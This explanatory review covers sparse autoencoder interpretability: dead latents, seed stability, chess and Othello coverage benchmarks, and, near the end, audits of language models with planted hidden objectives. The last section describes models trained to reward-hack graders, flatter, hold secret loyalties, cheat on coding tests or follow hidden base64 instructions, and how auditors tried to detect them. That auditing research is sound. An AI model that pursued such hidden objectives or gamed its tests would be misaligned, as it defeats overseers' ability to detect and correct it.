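The vector b learns the average activation slowly because the live latents learn it first. Large inputs amplify the effect of changes to the encoder weights but not of changes to b. Once the live latents reconstruct the average, little error remains to move b towards it. With γ at 30 or more, 75–90% of the latents were still dead after two million steps.

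Whether dead latents recover also depends on the absolute length of the average activation, which γ does not capture. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both had a γ of about 15 and started with about 98% of latents dead, but AlphaFold3's average activation was 160 times longer. After equal training, 98% of AlphaFold3's latents were still dead, compared with 83% of ESM3's.

### Starting b in the right place

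If the average activation causes the problem, one fix is to start training with b near that average. Simon and colleagues set b to the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to them. Before any training, this reduced the share of dead latents from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to almost zero on ESM3. The choice of median matters because a few extreme tokens can distort the mean. In one layer of ModernBERT, a language model, centring on the mean raised the dead share from 55% to 89%, while centring on the median eliminated dead latents.

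The researchers also counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had at least one latent that detected them with an F1 above 0.7. These are the results for a middle layer of ESM3:

| Latents | Concepts detected without centring | Concepts detected with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

Without centring, quadrupling the width added only 12 concepts, and the widest SAE found fewer than the narrowest SAE with centring. The researchers chose these concepts because latents for an older protein model had detected them at least moderately well, so the table compares the two methods but doesn't show how complete either list is.

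Centring did not eliminate dead latents in one of the models, the DNA model Evo1. Four of its 4,096 activation directions carry 99% of the variance. TopK selects latents aligned with those directions on nearly every input, and 73% of latents were dead at the start even with centring. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction reduced the share of dead latents to zero.

A JumpReLU SAE with centring had no dead latents on Evo1 or AlphaFold3, but its L0 was above 640, against a target of 64. Having no dead latents is therefore weak evidence of success unless L0 is also near its target.

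### Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss

Earlier methods tried to revive dead latents during training. Gao and colleagues combined two of them. They started each encoder row parallel to its decoder column, and they gave dead latents a separate task. Let e be the reconstruction error x − x̂. Among the dead latents, the method takes those with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and uses them to build an estimate ê of the error. It then adds

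(1/32)‖e − ê‖²

to the loss. The dead latents now receive a gradient towards whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct, for about 10% more computation.

Without either measure, up to 90% of latents died in an SAE with about two million latents trained on GPT-2 small. With both, only 7% were dead in the SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. The GPT-4 SAE therefore had nearly 15 million live latents, more than Anthropic's SAE with 34 million latents, although the two were trained on different models.

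The 90% figure is probably due to the extreme width and sparsity of Gao and colleagues' run. They used k = 32 and about 250 times as many latents as Simon and colleagues, who found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 with 8,192 latents and k = 64. The explanation for the deaths on AlphaFold3 doesn't apply here, because GPT-2's average activation is small relative to its variation and Gao and colleagues' standard recipe already started b at the geometric median.

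The auxiliary loss also applies a ReLU to the dead latents, so those with negative scores still get no gradient. On ESM3, the auxiliary loss left about 25% of latents dead, compared with 75% without it and almost none with centring. Simon and colleagues found that it mainly stops borderline latents from falling below zero while the set of latents that TopK selects is changing.

### How L0 and width change the dead count

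The TopK formula predicts more initial deaths in wider and sparser SAEs. With γ = 3 and k = 64, doubling the width from 8,192 to 16,384 raises the share of dead latents from 84% to 89%, so the number of live latents rises only from about 1,300 to 1,760. Raising k to 256 at a width of 8,192 lowers the dead share to 67%.

Trained SAEs show a similar pattern. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained TopK SAEs on text embeddings for medical search, with an extra loss that brings queries closer to relevant documents. They counted a latent as dead if it never fired on any of the 244,600 texts in the training collection or on any training query.

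| Embedding model | Latents | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 9,216 | 29.4% | 14.1% | 4.1% |
| Gemini, with auxiliary loss | 9,216 | 0.4% | 2.0% | not tested |
| BGE | 3,072 | 5.5% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

Quadrupling k quadruples the total number of firings, which may explain part of the fall in latents that never fire. Some latents that fired too rarely to appear in the sample at k = 64 may fire at least once at k = 256. However, if firings were evenly spread, each Gemini latent would fire on about 1,700 texts even at k = 64, so the sample was large enough to include any latent that fires at an ordinary rate.

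The auxiliary loss revived about 2,700 latents at k = 64, but search did not improve. Results on the medical collection used for training stayed about the same. Of ten comparisons on other collections, seven showed no clear change and three showed worse results. The auxiliary loss rewards latents for reducing leftover error, which may contain little that helps match a question with a document.

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained SAEs on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, with k from 16 to 256 and widths from 2,048 to 16,384, all with the auxiliary loss. Sparser and wider SAEs needed more data to bring their dead latents into use, and some of the sparsest never used the whole dictionary. In the sparser SAEs, width had no measurable effect on reconstruction error, possibly because the extra latents stayed dead.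 Comparing two widths may therefore show little about the effect of width unless the number of live latents also differs.

### Idle units and stuck units

A dead latent in an SAE and its direction add nothing to the loss, so training doesn't favor keeping the latent dead, but it also provides no gradient to revive it. In variational models, by contrast, the objective favors keeping over-pruned units inactive.

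Changing the starting point shows whether units die because switching them off improves the objective or because training stops at a poor solution. Trippe and Turner started a Bayesian network from its true weights, and training still switched many units off. Simon and colleagues changed only the starting value of b, and latents that would have died stayed alive. In simulated data with γ = 40, this also cut the reconstruction error by about a factor of ten at the same k, so the SAE with dead latents had stopped far from the best solution to its objective.

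Under a strong L1 penalty, it is harder to tell whether a dead latent is stuck or surplus. As Dorrell's cross-shaped data showed, an extra latent may be of no use once every reconstruction error is small compared with the penalty.

### Live latents and the number of features

An auditor has to interpret every live latent, but the number of live latents is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of features in the model. In the example with three colours and three shapes, nine live latents represented combinations of only six features. The count can also be too low. An uncentred SAE for ESM3 had only about 1,400 live latents out of 8,192 because of a poor starting value for b, and an auditor who took that count as the approximate number of features would have been misled.

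Some live latents are also of little use. With centring, nearly all 8,192 latents were live, but only about 5,000 scored above zero on a test of whether their strongest examples resemble one another. In Bouchacourt and Brison's BGE model with k = 64, about 2,900 latents were live, but only 2,379 fired on enough texts for the researchers to describe and test.

The count of dead latents is more useful for diagnosing training. If a wider dictionary has hardly more live latents, either the SAE already represents all the structure worth representing or training has failed to use the extra capacity. An auditor can retrain it with b initialised at the geometric median and with an auxiliary loss. If more latents then survive and reconstruction improves, training was at least part of the problem. Before discarding the latents that still don't fire, the auditor should run the SAE on text that contains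 the behaviour of interest, since a general sample may include too few examples to activate a rare latent.

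## One dictionary trained 96 times

An SAE's random starting weights also affect which latents it learns. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by training the same SAE 96 times. Each run trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents and a k of 64 on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. All runs used the same billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

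### How often each latent comes back

For each latent in one SAE, the researchers searched the other 95 for a latent whose decoder column had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The share of SAEs that contained a match is the latent's reappearance rate. They called a latent stable if its rate was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%.

Latents reappeared about 75% of the time on average. In the comparison of SAE designs, 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable, so the other 38% must have reappeared about 60% of the time on average to produce that figure. The comparison of widths gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same settings.

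An auditor who trained this SAE twice would therefore find no match for about a quarter of the latents. More than half of the unmatched latents would come from the middle group, whose latents often reappear. With only one repeat, the auditor couldn't distinguish them from latents that almost never reappear.

As a check, the researchers trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any latents were stable across seeds, yet automatic descriptions of them could still score well. Checking seed stability can therefore reveal a failure that is not apparent from readable descriptions.

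### Stable and unstable latents compared

Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Unstable latents also tended to respond to how words are spelled. Their typical descriptions were "Tor" or "wr" at the start of a word, while stable latents responded to reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy on a balanced test of 100 latents.

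The researchers then switched off random samples from each group and measured the damage to reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Because the unstable latents were less active, they switched off four of them for every stable one, which more than offset the difference in firing rate. Even so, removing the stable latents did far more damage on both measures.

### Why published figures range from 30% to over 90%

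*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reported much less agreement. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them, and two with 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even across nine Pythia runs, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

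Part of the difference comes from the matching rule. Paulo and Belrose pair the latents of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. They do this once for encoder rows and once for decoder columns, and count a latent as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder columns and let several latents match the same one. Requiring one-to-one pairs hardly changed which latents matched in their SAEs. The encoder requirement may matter more, because absorption, for example, can change a latent's encoder row without changing its decoder column.

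Other choices also affect the figure. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) ignores the sign of the similarity, so latents pointing in opposite directions can match. It also counts a latent as live only if its encoder row and decoder column have a similarity above 0.1. This removes latents whose weights have collapsed, but would keep dead latents whose row and column still match as they did at the start of training. The choice of summary matters too, since one could describe the 96 GPT-2 runs as 75% shared, 52% stable or 10% unstable.

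The remaining differences come from the SAEs themselves. In Paulo and Belrose's tests on Pythia-160M, agreement fell as width or k increased and rose with longer training. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs at the same width on GPT-2:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
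| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k. The L1 SAEs were the most stable but had the worst reconstruction for their L0. JumpReLU was a better compromise. At an L0 of 93, it reconstructed as well as TopK at an L0 of 80 and had a third as many unstable latents.

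Width had no consistent effect on the unstable share. Increasing the width from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the share from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it slightly at layer 10. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6.2% to 46.8%. A wider SAE can have many more stable latents even if their share falls. At layer 7 of GPT-2, the number of stable latents rose from about 7,300 to 28,300, though these may not include the original 7,300.

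In the main GPT-2 setting, the unstable share fell early in training, then levelled off, and was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, 2% of latents had a strict match in the reference, and after 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction was only modestly worse even at 5 million.

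### A consistency score that reverses the ranking

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely report how well independent runs agree. Their score avoids a cut-off for matches. For two dictionaries with n latents each and decoder columns aᵢ and bⱼ, it is

(1/n) × the sum of |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)| over the best one-to-one pairing

A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are the same up to order and sign. A score of 0.8 could mean that every pair is fairly similar, or that most pairs are nearly identical and the rest are unrelated. The TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M were closer to the second case, with 83% of pairs having a similarity above 0.58. A language model rated how similar the descriptions in each pair were in meaning, giving a sample of these pairs 8.3 out of 10 and the least similar pairs 1.7.

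On Pythia-160M, TopK scored 0.82, JumpReLU 0.49 and the standard L1 design 0.47, each at its most consistent setting. L1 came last here, but Gerasimov and colleagues found it the most stable, and Paulo and Belrose found it more stable than TopK.

Dead and very rare latents probably explain much of the conflict. Song and colleagues average over every latent, and many latents in their L1 SAEs rarely fired and had little similarity between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues used an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents. The ranking also changed between models in Song and colleagues' tests, with JumpReLU rising to 0.74 and second place on Gemma 2 2B. Comparisons of stability between designs are therefore unreliable without checking how many latents are live in each.

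### Consistency and the right L0

Song and colleagues also tested the effect of a wrong k on simulated data. The data had 40 features in eight dimensions, with eight present on each input, and the SAEs had 40 latents. The SAEs recovered the true features best at k = 8. Recovery fell sharply at lower values of k, where the SAE had to merge or omit features. It fell more gradually at higher values, where the SAE could still represent every feature but could also learn near-duplicates.

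Eight dimensions are too few for a convincing test. The theorem Song and colleagues use to explain why TopK runs should agree requires every set of 2k decoder columns to be linearly independent. With k = 8, that means 16 independent directions, but an eight-dimensional space can have at most eight. Random directions also score high, since the closest of 40 typically has an absolute similarity of about 0.75 with any given feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's simulation with 50 features is stronger evidence for the same pattern.

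Nobody can measure recovery in a language model, so Song and colleagues suggest trying several values of k and looking for the one at which runs agree most. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, that value was 80 for both TopK and BatchTopK, out of six values from 20 to 640. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's similarity score and probing tests pointed to about 200 at the same layer. On Pythia-160M, runs agreed most at 20, the lowest value tried, and on GPT-2 the stable share also kept rising as k fell to 32.

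Choosing L0 by agreement between runs may give a value that is too low. The correlations that make latents mix features at a low L0 are the same in every run, so different runs could learn the same wrong latents. Song and colleagues list high consistency combined with poor reconstruction as a warning that k may be too small.

### Different latents in the same subspace

Unstable latents span fewer dimensions than stable ones, and they span similar directions in different runs. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of each group's decoder columns, which is roughly the number of dimensions the columns fill. With equal numbers of latents, it was 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for the unstable group and 80–81% for the stable group. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also described another run's unstable latents almost as well as that run's own main directions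 did.

This suggests that different runs divide up the same region in different ways. But the region is large, since an effective rank of 59–65% corresponds to about 450 to 500 dimensions. Even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would contain about 59% of the squared length of an average direction. So "lower-dimensional" here doesn't mean that an auditor could replace the unstable latents with a few axes.

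A simulation in only 32 dimensions illustrates the idea with 80 ordinary features and 20 more that all lie in one plane. The SAEs recovered the ordinary features in nearly every run, but latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Many sets of directions in a plane can reconstruct the same data, so the true ones have little advantage in training.

But freedom to rotate within the plane can't be the whole explanation. A similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees on either side, so two random directions in the plane match about a quarter of the time. If each SAE had 20 latents spread around the plane, almost every direction would have a match. The SAEs must have had fewer latents there, or latents that tilted out of the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence supports one possible mechanism but doesn't show that it accounts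 for every unstable latent.

### Predicting stability from one run

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of stability that don't require repeated training. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds, and labelled a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had none. They excluded latents with a match in only one.

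The best single predictor of stability was neighbour crowding, the average similarity between a latent's decoder column and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, crowding ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency and 87% for six measurements combined. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M also worked on larger Pythia models, and on GPT-2 after the measurements were rescaled.

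The researchers had expected the opposite, because a latent in a crowded region seems to have more alternatives. They suggest that crowded regions represent important concepts that every training run learns, while isolated latents may arise by chance from the starting weights. This is compatible with the subspace result, because directions can lie in the same few hundred dimensions without being close to one another.

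Crowding might also make it easier to match the wrong neighbour. To test this, Lim and colleagues compared when the matched latents fired. The typical correlation was 0.90, and the second-closest latent in the other run had almost no correlation. Most matches therefore seem to be genuine.

An audit can't rely on the predictor for the rarest latents, because it covers only those that fired at least 100 times in 1.3 million tokens. The runs also used the same data order, as did those of Gerasimov and colleagues and of Paulo and Belrose. Lim and colleagues think this makes latents easier to match, so two teams working independently may find less agreement than any of these studies did.

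In the same experiments, 64% of latents were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% were at k = 256. Dead latents explain part of the drop, but even among live latents only about 16% were stable. Pythia-70M's activations have just 512 dimensions, so with 256 latents active, many different dictionaries can probably reconstruct them.

### Same direction, same firing or same effect

In all these stability figures, two latents match if their directions are similar. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from firing on the same inputs and from having the same effect on the model's output when removed.

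Two latents can have the same direction but never fire together. This could happen if one detects a property in English text and the other detects it in French. Two latents with perpendicular directions could also always fire together and in the same proportion.

A latent's effect on the output depends on both when it fires and its direction. If the rest of the model were linear, the similarity of two latents' effects would be their firing similarity multiplied by the cosine between their directions after the later layers had transformed them. Those layers can turn perpendicular directions into the same output, so latents with perpendicular directions can still have the same effect. This measure compares effects input by input, so the English and French latents would have no similarity in effect.

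One-to-one matching also handles split latents badly, because it can pair the original latent with only one of its parts. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport, which can match one latent to several. They give each latent a weight proportional to its average squared activation, which they call its energy. They then find the way to move one SAE's weights onto the other's that minimizes the sum of each amount moved times 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is 1 if the two latents always fire in proportion and 0 if they never fire together.

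In a very small model trained on children's stories, two latents from different runs both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The method moved 99% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second's total. The second latent therefore covers nearly everything the first did and a good deal more, which an auditor would miss with a yes-or-no match.

Across three language models and two widths, the latents that held half of the energy accounted for 16–29% of the disagreement between runs. The weakest latents, with a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28–40%. Some of this disagreement may come from the method itself, which smooths the transport plan and so can measure disagreement even between an SAE and itself. Still, as in the GPT-2 results, the latents that do most of the reconstruction vary least between runs.

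### Making dictionaries more stable

Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary by combining their runs. They pooled the decoder columns from several SAEs, removed any that had a similarity of 0.7 or more with one already in the pool, and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Its probing accuracy with one latent was 0.673, compared with 0.656 for the ordinary one, and its descriptions were slightly more accurate. It did slightly worse on two tests of removing particular concepts.

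An SAE built from the least common latents in the pool reconstructed worse than one trained from random weights on the same small number of tokens. But when the researchers trained the SAE built from the most common latents, some of its latents moved towards directions that rarely reappear, so those directions must help with reconstruction. The method also requires several training runs, and by design it discards latents that appear in only a few of them.

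Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, try to improve stability within a single run. They require each latent's encoder row w and decoder column d to satisfy w·d = 1. To do this, they train an unrestricted vector a and calculate the encoder row as

w = a + [(1 − a·d)/‖d‖²]d

On Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 latents, this made the decoder columns from different seeds more similar and nearly eliminated dead latents without an auxiliary loss. It would not prevent absorption, though, because in the first-letter derivation the parent and child latents both satisfy w·d = 1 at every level of absorption. Training could therefore reach the same absorbed solution in every run.

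Some reports of stability come from runs that were not independent. Archetypal SAEs tie their latents' directions to training examples, but Brzozowski and Chung attribute the stability reported for these SAEs to runs that started from the same clustering of the data. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so latents from different Gemma Scope SAEs may look more alike than they would have with independent starts.

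### A defect or a free choice of basis

If several sets of latents describe the same subspace equally well, there is no single correct set that training should find. An auditor could then treat the subspace as the finding and any one set of latents as a convenient way to describe it. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard SAEs in general as useful ways of dividing up activations, not as complete lists of a model's features.

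Surplus latents can also cause disagreement between runs. In another of Song and colleagues' simulations, SAEs had 160 latents for 80 true features. The average similarity between the true features and their matched latents was 0.95, but the average between runs was only 0.77. Each run recovered nearly all the features, but the spare latents differed from run to run.

Neither explanation accounts for all of the instability. Training longer or changing the SAE design reduces it, and the pooled dictionary achieved nearly the same reconstruction with more reproducible latents. In those cases, training had produced an arbitrary dictionary when a more repeatable one was available. Latents that are still unstable after 10 billion tokens are more likely to reflect a free choice of basis, but some could be poor solutions that training can't escape.

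### When an unstable latent matters

Averaging can hide the effect of removing a latent that rarely fires. If a latent fires on one token in 100,000, and removing it raises the model's loss by 1 nat on those tokens, the average loss would rise by only 0.00001 nats. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of latents and averaged over ordinary text, so their test would almost certainly miss one important latent among about 1,600 unstable ones.

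Some latents that appear in one run but not another are also clear and specific. Paulo and Belrose describe one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 at predicting when it fired, but its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. They picked this example for its high score, and latents found in more runs generally had better descriptions.

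Repeating the training helps much more with some latents than others. If a latent appears in 60% of runs, four runs give a better than 95% chance of finding it at least once. If it appears in 5%, that takes 59 runs. Most of the extra latents an auditor would find with so many runs would probably be for word fragments. It therefore makes more sense to start from text that contains the behaviour of interest, look for latents that respond to it in any of a few runs, and measure the effect of removing each one on the inputs where it fires.

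## Board-game models with a known list of properties

Training an SAE repeatedly shows which latents reappear, but it can't reveal a property that every run misses. Finding such properties requires a list that doesn't come from the SAE. Board games provide one, because the rules determine what is on every square after any sequence of moves.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained over 500 SAEs on a chess model and over 500 on an Othello model, and checked them against lists of known board properties. Both models are small language models with 512-dimensional activations. The chess model learned from 16 million human games, and the Othello model from 20 million games of random legal moves. Although the models received only the moves and never the board, linear probes can read the board from their activations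 almost perfectly, so the information is there for an SAE to find.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

The main list for chess has 768 properties, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, such as "a white knight on f3". Othello has two colours of disc, so its list has 128 properties.

The first score, coverage, measures whether each property has a latent of its own. A latent counts as on when its activation is above a fraction t of its highest value, where the best t is usually between 0 and 0.2. Each property gets the highest F1 score that any latent achieves for it, and coverage is the average of these scores over the whole list. A coverage of 1 means that every property has a latent that detects it perfectly.

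The second score, board reconstruction, uses all the latents together:

1. On 1,000 games, find the properties that each latent detects with a precision of at least 0.95.
2. On 1,000 other games, predict that a property is present whenever at least one of its latents is on.
3. Calculate the F1 of these predictions for each position and take the average.

The reconstruction score for chess excludes pieces still on their starting squares, because their locations are easy to guess from how far the game has progressed. Including them raised the score of an SAE for the first layer from 0.01 to 0.52, although that layer contains very little information about the board.

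These are the best scores for each method at layer 6:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The partly random dictionaries described earlier scored close to trained ones on several tests, but SAEs for a random model scored very low on the board-game tests. The probes had the advantage of labelled training data. An appendix gives lower best scores for the chess SAEs, 0.41 and 0.67, so the exact values are uncertain, but the SAEs score well below the probes in both sets of results.

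Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many latents respond to combinations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. A latent for that pair detects the knight precisely but misses it whenever the pawn is elsewhere. Other latents can detect the knight in those positions, so the board can be read from the whole dictionary even though few squares have a single latent that tracks them well. A latent with perfect precision and an F1 of 0.48 has a recall of 0.48/(2 − 0.48), or about 32%.

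The SAE may not be the cause of the low coverage. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that the model represents it as a separate feature. If the chess model represents common arrangements of pieces, latents for those arrangements could be correct, though any one of them would still be a poor way for an auditor to locate the knight.

### Checks, forks and pins

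Karvonen and colleagues also tested 14 strategic concepts, which they chose from their knowledge of chess and earlier work on the chess program AlphaZero. These are the F1 scores for six of them:

| Property | Linear probe | Reconstruction | Best latent | Best latent, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
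| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player could give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The perfect score for check is less impressive because the game notation marks a check with a plus sign. The score for having a queen is weak evidence of what the trained model learned, since a random model does almost as well. Players usually lose their queens as the game goes on, so the length of the transcript is a good clue to whether a player still has one.

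The score of 0.54 for being able to give check is also close to the random model's. A latent that is always on has perfect recall, and its precision is the share p of positions with the property, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). If players could give check in 35% of positions, this latent would score 0.52. A coverage score therefore needs a baseline for each property, especially for common ones.

The probes did poorly on forks and pins, which suggests that the model may not represent them linearly. If it doesn't, an SAE can't be expected to find directions for them. Even when the rules are completely known, a list of facts about the game doesn't quite match the features the model uses.

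### How L0, the penalty and width changed the scores

Both scores were best near the elbow of the curve that relates L0 to loss recovered. Loss recovered is the share of the model's predictive performance that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. To the left of the elbow, the SAE loses information quickly, and to the right, extra active latents add little. The researchers also inspected latents by hand and found those near the elbow the most coherent.

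*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) repeated the chess tests and found that every design tended to do best at an L0 of 150 or less. Matryoshka SAEs, which resisted absorption in the first-letter tests, had no clear advantage. They got worse at higher L0, possibly because 150 active latents is a lot for a model with 512 dimensions.

Doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 latents made no visible difference to the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered, but it improved coverage and board reconstruction in both games. Someone comparing these SAEs only on L0 and loss recovered would have had no reason to choose the wider one, even though it captured the known board properties better.

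Coverage should rise a little with width even if the features don't improve, because it uses the best latent for each property and a wider dictionary has more to choose from. The comparison also stops at 16 latents per dimension. If splitting became severe in much wider dictionaries, coverage would fall because no single latent would match a whole property, but reconstruction could stay high because ten precise latents can jointly detect what one used to.

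The form of the penalty mattered too. Karvonen and colleagues introduced p-annealing, which replaces the L1 penalty with

λ(z₁ᵖ + z₂ᵖ + … + zₙᵖ)

and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 1, an activation of 0.1 adds a tenth as much to the penalty as an activation of 1. At p = 0.2, it adds 63% as much, so the penalty is closer to a count of active latents. SAEs trained this way had better coverage than those with a constant L1 penalty and were about level with Gated SAEs, which need 50% more computation per forward pass.

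### Later uses of the board-game tests

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, applied the tests to SAEs of eight designs for the Othello model. With default settings, their L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808, so the researchers compared SAEs with an L0 close to 219, all with 8,192 latents. Board reconstruction scores still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. Some of this spread may come from training details, because five of the SAEs came from Karvonen and colleagues and the other three used rescaled activations. An auditor who knew only the width and approximate L0 still could not have predicted how good the inventory was.

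They also found that the code for the coverage score divides by 192 properties, including 64 for empty squares that it doesn't score, so Othello coverage can't exceed 128/192, or 0.667. If the original 0.52 has the same problem, the average over the 128 scored properties would be 0.78, and much of the apparent shortfall in Othello would disappear.

Other researchers have used lists of game properties to select or judge models. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Maia-2, a chess model, and used 93 labelled concepts to decide which saved version to keep, because reconstruction loss alone wouldn't show whether the latents captured chess concepts. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) used the coverage score to judge a language model whose units are meant to be readable without an SAE.

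A UCLA thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, starts from the latents rather than the properties. For each latent, it fits a decision tree that uses hand-made game properties to predict when the latent fires. This can identify latents that represent a combination of properties, which would score poorly on coverage, but it misses any property that has no latent.

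### Partial lists for language models

The rules behind a language model's training text can't be listed in full, but an auditor can write a partial list. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* checked a public SAE for GPT-2 small against 83 hand-written concepts from unrelated subjects. Only seven had a matching latent, and one of those latents was causally inert. A few latents were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so matching each listed concept to its closest latent could make a dictionary seem to cover far more than it does.

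A list of known properties includes only those its writer thought of, whereas a hidden objective is worth auditing for because it might not be on anyone's list.

### Audits of models with planted traits

Researchers can give a model a known property through training, then ask auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden reward-hacking objective, which was to score well by exploiting flaws in how it was graded. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four human teams found the objective. The teams had a set of auditing tools, so this result does not show how much a particular dictionary contributed.

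AuditBench has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent questions each model using one extra tool, then makes ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

The SAE tool used one public dictionary for layer 50. Goodfire, the interpretability company that trained it, gives its L0 as 121. For 50 fixed prompts, the tool took the 50 strongest latents on each token. It then removed latents about syntax, and it also removed tokens whose latents didn't form a coherent theme. The researchers tried 11 thresholds for the coherence filter on 12 of the models. They did not repeat the audit with a dictionary that had a different width, L0 or training seed.

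Overall, the SAE gave the agent little benefit. It did help with models that opposed AI regulation, where successes in one group of 16 runs rose from 1 to 8, but other tools led to 14 or 15 successes on the same models. For a model that cheated on coding tests, the SAE showed latents related to the input and output formats of programming problems. These were a good clue to the cheating, but the agent didn't follow it up. A poor audit result therefore doesn't show that the dictionary lacked a relevant latent.

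The tool could also have hidden a relevant latent. About 121 latents are active on a token, so keeping only the strongest 50 discards more than half before any filtering by meaning. Goodfire had also removed about 3.5% of the SAE's latents before release because they were dead or related to harmful content. Removing the harmful ones is a sensible precaution for a public tool, but it leaves gaps in an inventory that an auditor might use to look for harmful traits.

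Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted three kinds of secret: a word, the user's gender, and how to follow instructions hidden in base64. They used existing public SAEs and ranked latents by

average activation on the chosen tokens × log(1/share of tokens on which the latent usually fires)

This ranking favours rare latents. A latent with an average activation of 2 that fires on 10% of tokens scores 4.6, using natural logarithms, while one with an activation of 1 that fires on 0.01% scores 9.2. AuditBench's ranking by strength would reverse their order, so two auditors with the same SAE could read different lists.

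SAE latents generally helped a small language model guess the secret, but less than prefilling the model's answer with words like "My secret is", which succeeded over 90% of the time for two of the three secrets. The main comparison is between extraction methods, so it doesn't show how much the SAE result depends on the dictionary.

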